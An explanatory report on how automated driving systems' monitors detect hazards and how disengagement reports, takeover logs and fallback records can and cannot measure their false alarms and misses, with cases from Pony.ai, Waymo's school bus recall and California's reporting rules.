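# Disengagement reports and fallback logs as field data on monitor performance

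## How automated vehicles detect trouble, hand over control and record it

An automated driving system is hardware and software that can do all the driving, including steering, braking and watching the road, without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Companies run these systems in robotaxis and trucks. They test new versions on public roads, often with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the vehicle and can take over. Because sensors can fail, software can crash and fog can come in, the vehicles also carry monitors, which are components that check during the drive whether the system is working properly and its operating conditions are still suitable, and raise an alarm if not.

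A monitor can fail by raising an alarm when no response is needed, or by missing a problem that needs one. It is hard for people outside the company to learn how often either error happens on real roads. The public evidence comes mostly from records kept for other purposes, such as reports of takeovers, in which control passed from the system to a person, and counts of vehicles that stopped by themselves. Interpreting these records requires some knowledge of how events on the road are logged.

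### Who drives, and who has to respond

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard by an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives with more or less assistance. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. A Level 4 system must also be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without anyone's help. A Level 5 system must do the same, with no limits on where and when it works.

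For Levels 3 and 4, those limits form the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the developer built the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Other limits can be much less definite. In another example, a highway system that needs visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they have worn away. It continues by other means, such as following the car ahead, and asks a person to take over only when the lines disappear again for longer. SAE International leaves it to the system to determine when such a change requires a response, so in practice the developer sets the threshold. Two companies with the same written domain may therefore log different numbers of alarms on the same stretch of worn lane lines.

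The fallback is the response to a system failure or to leaving the domain. A person can perform it by driving on. A vehicle performs it with a minimal risk maneuver, such as switching on its hazard lights and pulling onto the shoulder. The maneuver ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" depends on the circumstances, and the standard also accepts a stop in the vehicle's lane of travel.

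The standard distinguishes being receptive to an alarm from monitoring. A person can hear a fire alarm without having been watching it, and a Level 3 user needs only that sort of readiness. Safety drivers have a heavier duty: *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the test rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2026, requires them to watch the road, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. A safety driver may therefore catch a hazard that no monitor flagged and that a Level 3 owner looking at something else may well miss.

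### What the monitors check

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for systems with machine learning, sort monitors by what they check. Environment monitors check for conditions in which the system performs poorly, such as bad weather, and so cover much of the operational design domain. Health monitors check the system's internal state. Behaviour monitors compare inputs and outputs with fixed bounds, such as a top speed that is lower in rain.

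Much health monitoring consists of routine checks repeated at high speed. According to Parcel and Postal Technology International, the truck developer Kodiak evaluates more than 1,000 processes and components ten times a second, including tire pressure and oil level, and the truck pulls over if any of them leaves its permitted range. *Capability spotlight*, from the truck developer Aurora, describes components that constantly report diagnostic checks to one another. Tiny error rates add up at Kodiak's pace, since 10,000 evaluations a second make 36 million an hour. If one in a billion were wrong (an invented figure) and each error stopped the truck, it would pull over unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving.

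Checks on perception are harder to build, because there is no oil gauge for whether a camera network has recognized a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method in which the network learns to output a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, next to each prediction P. During training, the developer computes the error on

cP + (1 − c)T

where T is the true answer. A low c moves the result towards the truth and shrinks the error, but the training adds a penalty for low c. The network does best by lowering c only where its prediction is likely to be wrong. The resulting number is not a probability, so engineers have to find by testing the value below which the alarm should fire, and they have to find it again whenever the model changes.

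An alternative is to alter the input slightly, mostly in the features that matter most to the prediction, and count how many of the altered versions produce the same answer. If the answer often changes, the prediction gets low confidence. But an object unlike anything in the training data can produce the same wrong answer every time, and that answer then gets high confidence. A recall by the developer Avride may be an example of this problem. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company states that its system could execute inaccurate sideways maneuvers "with high confidence", so a monitor triggered by low confidence would not have caught them.

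Making monitors more sensitive does not always make a vehicle safer. Bloomfield and colleagues list both oversensitive and insensitive monitors as sources of unsafe behaviour, and they ask developers to analyse the trade-off for the vehicle as a whole.

### A false alarm in Fremont

On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car was driving in Fremont, California, when a diagnostic check compared two values for the car's location. They differed by a negligible rounding error, but the check classified the difference as a location mismatch and shut down the automated driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt. According to Pony.ai's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), the company corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day.

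The false alarm created a hazard where there had been none, because it triggered a shutdown. If it had led to a controlled stop instead, it might have been only a nuisance, as false alarms often are. NHTSA noted that the car was operating in driverless mode, so no safety driver was at the wheel to steer away from the sign.

This much detail about the event is public because it ended in a crash and, four months later, a recall. If a safety driver had grabbed the wheel in time, Pony.ai's yearly report to California would probably have listed the same rounding error as a disengagement after a detected failure, although only the check had failed.

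### How an event gets into a log

An automated driving system often requests help from a person. In a Level 3 car, it issues a request to intervene and should then keep driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. A driverless vehicle can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere supplies information or advice but the vehicle still drives itself. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

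One event can also trigger many requests for help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis made so many requests for remote confirmation at dark traffic signals that the delays added to the gridlock, according to an entry in AI Incident Database's *Waymo's autonomous driving system*. Counting the requests in that evening's log as separate tests of the monitors would overstate the evidence, because they shared a single cause.

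A person may also take over without a request from the vehicle. According to a document published by the California Transportation Commission, Aurora has put two people in its test vehicles for this purpose: an operator who watches the surroundings, and a co-pilot who watches the driving system and warns the operator of misbehavior that the vehicle's displays may not indicate. The co-pilot is in effect looking for problems the monitors have missed, but an unrequested takeover does not always mean they missed one, since a cautious driver may act before an alarm is due or when none is needed.

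The vehicle can also stop itself, and the second part of Aurora's *Capability spotlight* describes how a truck does this. Remote staff receive a description of the fault, the state of the vehicle and the sensor feeds. If the fault requires it, the truck pulls on to the shoulder and stays there while a specialist tries to clear the problem. If that works, the truck signals and rejoins the traffic. One fault has then produced an alarm, a stop and a remote session, which may count as one entry or three depending on who is counting and for what purpose.

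Many events never lead to a takeover or a stop. If a computing module fails in a Level 4 system, the system may switch to a backup module and drive on. The monitor has worked correctly in that case, but the event may leave no record outside the company's own diagnostics. The absence of an alert doesn't create a record either, even when there was a hazard and the vehicle got past it by luck.

### Four outcomes and two rates

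Analysts judge a monitor by comparing what it did with what the situation required. There are four possible outcomes. A correct alarm is a timely alarm for a hazard or failure that needs a response. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm but nothing needs a response. A miss occurs when a hazard or failure needs a response but the monitor raises no timely alarm, so an alarm half a second before impact can still count as a miss. Correct silence occurs when nothing needs a response and the monitor raises no alarm.

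Take an invented fleet that drives 20,000 miles in 1,000 hours and meets 50 hazards that need a response:

| | Response needed | No response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | 40 correct alarms | 60 false alarms |
| No timely alarm | 10 misses | correct silence (no natural count) |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of all real hazards:

miss rate = misses / (misses + correct alarms) = 10 / 50 = 20%

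The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the time or distance driven, here 60 / 1,000 = 0.06 per hour, or 3 per 1,000 miles. A percentage would be more natural, but it would require counting every occasion on which the monitor correctly raised no alarm. That count depends on how an occasion is defined, since an uneventful hour could count as one occasion or, if each of Kodiak's checks counts separately, as 36 million.

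Reducing one rate tends to increase the other. If the engineers in this example raise the alarm threshold, false alarms might fall from 60 to 20 while misses rise from 10 to 18. The drop in logged alarms from 100 to 52 would look like progress, even though the miss rate would have risen from 20% to 36%.

Everything in the table depends on someone judging whether a response was needed, which can be difficult, as the empty bag shows. Stopping was sensible given what the vehicle's sensors had detected, but an empty bag required no response. The definitions used here are based on what was actually in the road, so the stop counts as a false alarm. An analyst can apply these definitions only with better information than the monitor had.

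### The three kinds of record

Companies testing in California sent the DMV a yearly disengagement report, which gave the miles driven in autonomous mode and the switch-offs that met the state's definition, roughly those that followed a detected failure or that safety required. A takeover log, kept by a company or a research team, covers every change of control from the system to a person, whoever started it, and often includes sensor data from the seconds around it. Fallback and stop counts come mainly from vehicles with nobody at the wheel. They count minimal risk maneuvers, or vehicles stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves them.

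California began collecting disengagement reports in 2014 and replaced them in April 2026 with reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. None of the three kinds of record was designed to measure monitor performance.

The balance between them is shifting as safety drivers leave the vehicles. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports that companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless. During the driverless miles, nobody sat in the driver's seat to step in without being asked. Unless a remote assistant happened to notice, a problem the monitor missed could come to light only through its consequences, such as a crash, a blocked lane or a complaint.

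## What a takeover log can and cannot show about misses and false alarms

An analyst needs a list of hazards to work out how often a monitor misses them, but a takeover log lists changes of control. Hazards often lead to takeovers, but many takeovers involve no hazard and some hazards lead to no takeover. With extra work, an analyst can sort the log entries into correct alarms, false alarms and misses, but this cannot recover the hazards that never produced an entry.

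### From log entries to outcomes

When the system starts a takeover, a monitor has raised an alarm, but the log entry alone does not show whether the alarm was correct. The safety driver should take over either way, so the driver's response is not evidence that anything was wrong. Pony.ai's rounding error in Fremont would have produced the same kind of entry as a real loss of position. A log that records only who started the takeover also does not distinguish timely alarms from late ones, which count as misses.

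Driver-initiated takeovers are harder to classify. The monitor may have missed a hazard, the driver may have been overcautious, or the driver may have reacted to a real hazard half a second before a timely alarm would have sounded. Once the driver has steered away, the car is on a different path and that alarm may never sound, so the log cannot show whether the monitor would have fired slightly later or not at all. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the end of a shift.

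| What happened on the road | Entry in the takeover log | What it may have been |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm sounds and the driver takes over | Takeover started by the system | Correct alarm, false alarm, or a miss if the alarm came too late |
| The driver takes over without an alarm | Takeover started by the driver | Miss, correct silence, or a driver who beat a timely alarm |
| An alarm sounds and the vehicle copes by itself | None | Correct alarm or false alarm |
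| A hazard passes with no alarm and no takeover | None | Miss |
| Nothing needs a response and nothing happens | None | Correct silence |

The log therefore supplies two totals: A, the takeovers that the system started, and D, those that drivers started. To get from these to error rates, an analyst needs three more quantities. Let p be the share of A that were correct alarms, q the share of D that were real misses, and u the number of hazards that neither the monitor nor the driver noticed. Leaving aside late alarms and alarms that led to no takeover,

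false alarms = (1 − p)A

miss rate = (qD + u) / (qD + u + pA)

Reviewers can estimate p and q from the recordings of each takeover, but not u, because the unnoticed hazards are in recordings that nobody had a reason to open.

### Google's first report to California

The first disengagement report that Google's self-driving project (now Waymo) sent to California, covering September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much depends on the quantities missing from a takeover log. It lists 272 takeovers after the car detected a failure and 69 that the drivers started. Google replayed the drivers' takeovers in simulation to estimate what the car would have done if left alone, and predicted that it would have come into contact with something in 13 cases.

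If those 13 were the misses and no hazard went unnoticed, the miss rate depends on how many of the 272 alarms were correct. If all of them were, the monitors missed 13 of 285 known hazards, or 4.6%, and there were no false alarms. If only 27 were correct, about one in ten, the monitors missed 13 of 40, or 32.5%, and there were 245 false alarms. The report does not show which case is closer to the truth, because it counts detected failures without showing how many of them needed a response.

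Treating every alarm as correct makes oversensitive monitors look better than they are. Suppose a second company had the same 13 predicted contacts but ten times as many alarms, 2,720, because harmless rounding errors triggered its diagnostic checks. Its apparent miss rate would be 13 in 2,733, or about 0.5%, which is about a tenth of Google's, only because of the false alarms.

The figure of 13 is uncertain too. A driver can also prevent a dangerous near miss, which needs a response even if it would not have ended in contact. If all 69 driver takeovers were misses, the miss rate would be 20% with 272 correct alarms and 72% with 27. Counting hazards that the drivers did not notice would raise all of these rates. For example, if they overlooked another 13 hazards, the 4.6% would become 8.7% and the 32.5% would become 49%.

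The two counts may also cover different kinds of failure. A detected failure may be a sensor that has stopped sending data, whereas a predicted contact may come from a car that misjudged a gap with all its equipment working. A health monitor could detect every dead sensor on a car that had no monitor for misjudged gaps. Dividing one count by the sum of both would then give an average over several monitors, possibly including some the car did not have.

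### Why checking only some events distorts both rates

Medical researchers ran into the same difficulty with screening tests. To find out how often a cheap test misses a disease, they compare it with a more reliable procedure such as a biopsy. But doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who tested positive. Most of the sick patients who tested negative never have one, so the researchers don't count them, and the test seems to miss fewer cases than it does. Statisticians call this verification bias. Takeover logs are prone to it because people check only the takeovers.

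The invented fleet with 40 correct alarms, 60 false alarms and 10 misses in 20,000 miles shows the size of the effect. Suppose its drivers reacted to 4 of the 10 missed hazards and also took over 20 times when nothing needed a response. Reviewers who check every takeover will find 40 correct alarms and 4 misses, so they will report a miss rate of 4 in 44, or 9%, when the true rate is 10 in 50, or 20%.

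Reviewers can overestimate or underestimate the false-alarm rate. If they calculate it as a percentage of harmless occasions, the only such occasions in the log are the 60 false alarms and the 20 needless driver takeovers. They would conclude that the monitor raises an alarm on 75% of harmless occasions, because the log omits nearly all the hours in which the monitor correctly stayed silent. Counting false alarms per mile avoids this error and gives the correct rate of 3 per 1,000 miles, as long as someone checks every alarm. If the staff save time by opening only the recordings with hard braking or a swerve, they might see 30 of the 40 correct alarms but only 10 of the 60 false ones. They would then report 0.5 false alarms per 1,000 miles.

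In principle, reviewers could also watch a random tenth of the hours with no log entry and multiply the misses they find by ten. When hazards are rare, this is slow and the estimate is noisy. The invented fleet drove for 1,000 hours, and the driver did not notice 6 of its misses. A reviewer who watches 100 randomly chosen hours has a 53% chance of finding none of the six (0.9 to the sixth power, if they are scattered at random). Finding one would give an estimate of 10, and finding two would give 20.

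Reviewers can do better by watching all the stretches where trouble is likely, such as those where the vehicle came close to a pedestrian, and a small random share of the rest. They then weight each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a miss found in a portion sampled at 5% counts as 20. This weighting corrects the bias if the company knows those chances, which requires choosing the sample by a fixed rule. It does not help with objects the sensors failed to record, because reviewers are watching the same recording.

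In their report on safety arguments, Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of objection to a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Unchecked silence is an undercutting defeater. It removes most of the reason for believing that the fleet's monitor misses no more than 9% of hazards, but it doesn't show that the monitor misses more.

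### Estimating the hazards that nobody noticed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of the lake's fish. The method also works with two observers who look for the same events. On a test vehicle, these could be the monitor and the safety driver.

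Suppose that after a season of testing, reviewers have confirmed the following hazards:

| | Driver noticed | Driver did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor detected | 30 | 20 |
| Monitor did not detect | 15 | unknown |

The monitor detected 50 hazards and the driver noticed 45. Of the driver's 45, the monitor also detected 30, or two thirds. If the driver's hazards are a fair sample of all hazards, then the monitor detected about two thirds of the total as well. Its 50 detections are two thirds of 75, which is the same sum as

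estimated total = 50 × 45 / 30 = 75

The table accounts for 65 of these, so both missed about 10 hazards. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of real hazards for which it raised an alarm, works out to 50 / 75, or 67%. Counting only the 65 known hazards would have given 77%.

The estimated sensitivity equals 30 / 45, the number of hazards that both the driver and the monitor detected divided by the number that the driver noticed. The 20 that only the monitor detected are not in this formula, so false alarms mistaken for hazards inflate the estimated total without changing the estimated sensitivity. Needless driver takeovers do change it. If 5 of the 15 hazards in the bottom row were actually needless takeovers by a nervous driver on an empty road, the sensitivity should be 30 / 40, or 75%. Reviewers with little time should therefore check the driver's list first.

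The correction also needs a long list of hazards. With only 45, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 53% to 80% around the estimate of 67%. That range includes the naive figure of 77%, so a fleet would have to collect several times as many events to distinguish the corrected estimate from the naive one.

The method's other weakness is that it requires the two observers to be independent, and more data will not fix this. The chance that the monitor detects a given hazard must not depend on whether the driver detects it. On the road it often will, because low sun dazzles both cameras and people, and a child behind a parked van is hidden from both.

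Imagine 100 hazards in good light, of which the monitor and the driver each detect 80%, and 100 in low sun, of which each detects 20%. Within each group, their detections are independent. Both detect the same 64 hazards in good light and the same 4 in low sun, for an overlap of 68, and each detects 100 in total. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147 hazards instead of 200, which puts the monitor's sensitivity at 68% instead of the true 50%. The sensitivity estimate is too high because the same hazards tend to be hard for both, so their detections overlap more than the formula assumes.

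Analysts can reduce the error by estimating each group separately. The estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 in good light and 20 × 20 / 4 = 100 in low sun, and both are correct. But the low-sun estimate rests on only four joint detections. If chance had produced two, the estimate would have been 200. Separating the groups also does not help count hazards that neither observer could have detected in any light, because those hazards are not recorded in any cell of the table.

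The formula can also underestimate the monitor's performance. Observers like Aurora's co-pilots concentrate on the places where the monitors are weak, which is sensible for safety but makes the overlap too small.

### Why the alarm has to be silent

An audible alarm invalidates this calculation because it tells the driver where to look, so the driver is no longer an independent observer. With the same hazards as in the first table and an alarm that sounds in the cab, the driver reacts to all 50 hazards that the monitor detects, including 20 the driver would otherwise have missed, and to the 15 that only the driver noticed. The overlap rises to 50 and the driver's total to 65. The formula then gives 50 × 65 / 50 = 65, which leaves no hazards that both missed, and the sensitivity returns to the naive 77%.

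An ordinary takeover log is even less useful, because it assigns each event to the driver or the alarm, whichever came first. If the driver acts first, the system hands over control and the alarm may never sound. If the alarm comes first, the entry does not show whether the driver had already noticed the problem. Google's 272 and 69 are therefore separate lists with no recorded overlap by construction, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

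In shadow mode, the monitor runs in the vehicle and logs its alarms without sounding them or affecting the driving. The driver supervises as before. Analysts later compare the times of the alarms with those of the driver's takeovers and count a joint detection when an alarm and a takeover are close enough together. Because the alarm cannot have prompted the driver, the method can again use the overlap.

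Analysts have to define how close in time an alarm must be to a takeover to count as a detection, and a wide window inflates the monitor's sensitivity. A monitor that fires once a minute will have an alarm within 30 seconds of every takeover, so it would score 100% sensitivity with no skill. Analysts therefore have to fix the window in advance and report false alarms next to sensitivity. They also have to decide how to treat cases where the driver acts before any alarm. The monitor can keep running while the person steers, but the steering changes the situation and may remove the cause of an alarm that was about to fire. Replaying the event in simulation can suggest whether the alarm would have fired.

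Shadow mode is also a good way to look for false alarms, because the system usually drives on after a silent alarm and the recording shows the next ten seconds. If the alarm were audible, the driver would intervene and nobody would find out what would have happened otherwise. If the vehicle passed an empty bag without incident, the alarm was very probably false. A vehicle sometimes avoids a real hazard by luck, so reviewers still have to check how close it came.

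Silencing the monitor's alarm is risky because nobody responds to a hazard that only it detects. A developer can limit the risk by leaving the old monitor switched on and running only the new one in shadow mode. The old monitor's alarms will still prompt the driver, though, so analysts have to exclude those events or find another observer for them. Silencing the alarm stops the monitor from influencing the driver, but the same conditions, such as low sun, can still make both miss a hazard.

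### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A driverless vehicle has no safety driver as the second observer, so people outside the company may be the first to notice a miss. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses filmed the robotaxis.

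Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

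No part had broken, and Waymo stressed that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional. The system made its decision in the normal way, but from a bad prediction, so a health monitor would have found nothing to report. To catch the error, a behaviour monitor would have needed a rule that the car stays stopped while the stop arm is extended, and an independent way to detect that the arm was extended. Each time a car passes an extended stop arm without an alarm counts as a miss, whether a monitor failed or the car had no monitor for that error.

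Waymo's own checks did find some of these events. The company said the first one it knew of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued. It said it found this event through "field monitoring". Waymo had received no citation for the event. In October, its engineers traced the behaviour while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses this way.

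Outsiders were finding them at the same time. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta, also on 22 September. That car had stopped, then driven around the front of a bus and past children getting off. The agency had only one report, but according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency considered earlier similar incidents highly likely.

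According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a company spokesperson explained the Atlanta case differently, saying the car had approached from an angle at which it could not see the lights or the stop sign. If so, a monitor that relied on the car's cameras would have had the same blind spot, as would anyone who later reviewed the car's recordings, but a camera on the bus would not have.

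The Austin Independent School District had such cameras, and they had recorded 12 passings by October, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 29 October the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo demanding immediate action, and the next day Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on a software fix. The letter may not have prompted the decision, since engineers were already working on the problem. Waymo installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

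Later that month, Austin ISD wrote again in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counting 19 passings since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November, though some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. On 24 November, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA's defects office in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided to issue one on 2 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, reporting no collisions.

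Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations, while the school district counted 19 passings. Waymo counted citations that it had linked to one software fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the district counted every passing it had on film. Records kept by outsiders are also filtered. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that a program selects possible violations from the bus footage, a contractor's staff discard those that do not seem to break the law, and the district's police decide which of the rest deserve a citation. Cities without cameras on their buses add little to the count.

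Some of the passings may have had another cause. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations in a period beginning in May 2025. Waymo says the fault first appeared in the August release, so it would not explain any earlier passing.

A passing on 12 January 2026, after the fix, went differently. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them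 before the Waymo.

The request was a correct alarm, and a person overruled it. If Waymo scored its monitors by treating its agents' answers as the truth, it would count this event as a false alarm. Bus cameras and federal investigators revealed the mistake, but most remote answers get no such check. A company that labels its alarms this way will therefore overestimate its false alarms and won't notice some of its operators' errors.

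Nobody outside Waymo can turn these events into a miss rate, because the number of stopped buses the cars encountered is not public. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes a statement from the company's chief safety officer that mentions "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Dividing Austin's 1.5 passings a week by that figure would give a misleadingly small number, because the dividend covers violations filmed in one city and the divisor covers encounters in all of them.

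NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is the right denominator for a rate of passings. Waymo also had to state when the system had asked for remote help in each incident and how the company had first learned of it. With complete answers, NHTSA could sort the passings into those found only by Waymo's monitoring, those found only by outsiders and those found independently by both. Capture-recapture uses these counts to estimate how many passings neither found, and a camera on a bus is a fairly independent observer. The estimate would hold only where buses carry cameras, and only if Waymo had kept looking for passings without waiting for citations.

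On 6 November 2026, after the recall, NHTSA opened a further investigation into whether the software fix had been adequate, noting that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the fault had been on the road in most of the fleet for only about two months before the fix, so a smaller number of passings per week could still add up to a majority over a longer period afterwards. The pace does seem to have dropped in Austin, where CBS News counted at least four violations from the update to late January, a period that included the winter holidays. Determining whether the cars became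 less likely to pass any given bus would require knowing how many buses they met before and after the update, and those numbers have not been public.

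## Which takeovers California required companies to report, 2014 to 2026

California's disengagement reports give the number of miles driven, which the school bus records lack. The count of events is less reliable than the mileage because companies had to report only some takeovers, and the state's one-sentence definition left each company to judge which ones qualified.

### Two cases in one sentence

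The DMV adopted its first rules for testing automated vehicles in May 2014. They took effect on 16 September, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Testing Rules* (2014). Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) described the reporting requirement as a log of when and why the automated function shut off, but the DMV did not require companies to report every shut-off.

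The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode in either of two cases. In one, "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". In the other, safety "requires" the test driver to switch the system off and take "immediate manual control". The DMV explained at the time that it did not want companies to report each "common or routine disengagement". Waymo (2016) quoted this explanation in its filing for the year to November 2016.

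Both cases depend on a judgment that the regulation leaves open. A laser sensor that stops sending data has clearly failed, but it is less clear whether a position estimate has failed when it is slightly off for a tenth of a second. Waymo counted an issue as a failure if it might affect safe operation, and the car then handed over control at once. These handovers came mainly from a lost connection between the main and backup driving systems, odd readings of position or acceleration, and anomalies in the checks on steering and braking. The cars also handed over control many other times because of minor anomalies, which Waymo did not count as failures.

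Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving project until 2013 and owns some Google stock, points out in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021) that most software is full of code that checks for unusual situations. Only a few of these situations need a person to take over. A company that counted all of them as failures would report far more disengagements than Waymo with the same car.

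Because this part of the definition covers only "detected" failures, a component failure that no monitor detects enters the report only if the driver notices something and has to take over. The count of detected failures is therefore a count of alarms, and it falls when engineers raise an alarm threshold.

The word "requires" can refer to what the driver could know at the time or to what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose a driver brakes because a cyclist swerves towards the car. Braking looks necessary to a driver with a second to decide, but the recording may later show that the car had already begun to slow down. The takeover then counts only under the first reading. "Immediate" is also ambiguous. A driver who sees roadworks far ahead and calmly takes the wheel has prevented trouble, but arguably did not need immediate control.

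### What companies had to write down

The California DMV changed the required details once. It proposed new ones in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) and modified the text in October and November 2017, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). Its *Order to Adopt* sets out the result. Waymo's 2016 filing shows what companies had to supply before the change.

| Detail | Before the 2018 revision | After it |
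|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Yes | Yes |
| Cause, such as weather or construction | Yes | Yes, in plain language |
| Whether it was part of a planned test | Yes | No |
| Time from the alert until the driver had control | Yes | No |
| Who started it | No | Yes |
| Whether the vehicle could run without a driver | No | Yes |
| Whether it had a driver at the time | No | Yes |
| Autonomous miles per vehicle per month | Yes | Yes |

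Waymo attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements in 2016 to a "software discrepancy", 30 to an unwanted maneuver and 20 to a "perception discrepancy". The causes that the state had listed, such as weather and construction, were rare. An outsider could not tell from a label like "software discrepancy" whether a monitor had caught a serious fault or had misfired. From 2018, the state addressed this by requiring companies to describe the facts in enough detail for a non-technical reader to understand what had triggered the event.

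Before the revision, the rules required companies to say whether each disengagement was part of a planned test, but the answers were of little use. ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* reports that Bosch had 625 disengagements in 942 miles and called all of them planned technology tests. Waymo said all 124 of its disengagements occurred during planned testing. Waymo apparently meant that its test drives were planned, while Bosch seems to have meant that the disengagements themselves were. If so, Bosch may not have needed to report most of them, because a scheduled disengagement is neither a detected failure nor a necessary takeover.

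The DMV also dropped the only detail about the timing of alarms. In the events Waymo could measure, its drivers took control an average of 0.90 seconds after the alert. The drivers reacted quickly, but this average doesn't show whether the alarms came early enough, which depends on how long the drivers had before the hazard became unavoidable.

Two other proposals from 2017 would have been more useful for judging monitors. The DMV wanted companies to state whether each disengagement was safety-related or a planned test, and what type of incident the driver had prevented by taking over. The adopted text includes neither requirement. The later reports therefore show who started each takeover and briefly describe the cause, but companies did not have to say what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

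The adopted list does not include a date either. Waymo's 2016 filing gave the month of each event, which is enough to match disengagements to monthly mileage but not to group events that share a cause.

New companies could also stay out of the public record for a long time. A company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to 30 November of the following year, and was due on 1 January. A company that received its permit in early January could therefore test for almost 23 months before its first reporting period ended.

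### How companies read the rule

Waymo has given the fullest account of how it chose which takeovers to report. In the 2016 reporting year, its cars drove 635,868 autonomous miles in California. The company said they switched out of autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, but it classed only 124 of these switch-offs as reportable. Even if "many thousands" meant just 3,000, the report included about 4% of them, and classing another 4% as reportable would have doubled the published count.

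Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or to smooth the traffic flow. Its engineers replayed these takeovers in simulation. Templeton writes that the company disregarded a takeover if nothing bad would have happened without it. In its filing, Waymo describes simulation as a way to find the events that mattered for safety, but doesn't say that it left out all the others.

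Waymo's criteria for reporting a takeover covered more than predicted collisions. Google's first report included 56 driver takeovers for which simulation had predicted no contact. The 2016 list also includes ten takeovers attributed to another road user's reckless behavior, which may have been dangerous whether or not a collision would have followed.

After the first report, Waymo's total rate fell sharply, from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Nearly all of the drop came from detected failures, the most urgent kind of alarm, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Necessary driver takeovers fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo describes using simulation only for the drivers' takeovers, so simulation does not explain the sharp fall. The equipment may have become more reliable, or the engineers may have removed false alarms or raised a threshold. Waymo writes that it set its thresholds conservatively,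 but gives no figures for them in either year.

For 2018, Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles, compared with one per 5,595 the year before, and presented this as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. The cars may have improved, but Waymo did not say in its blog post about the results how many takeovers it left out in either year, so readers cannot check whether it applied the same threshold in both.

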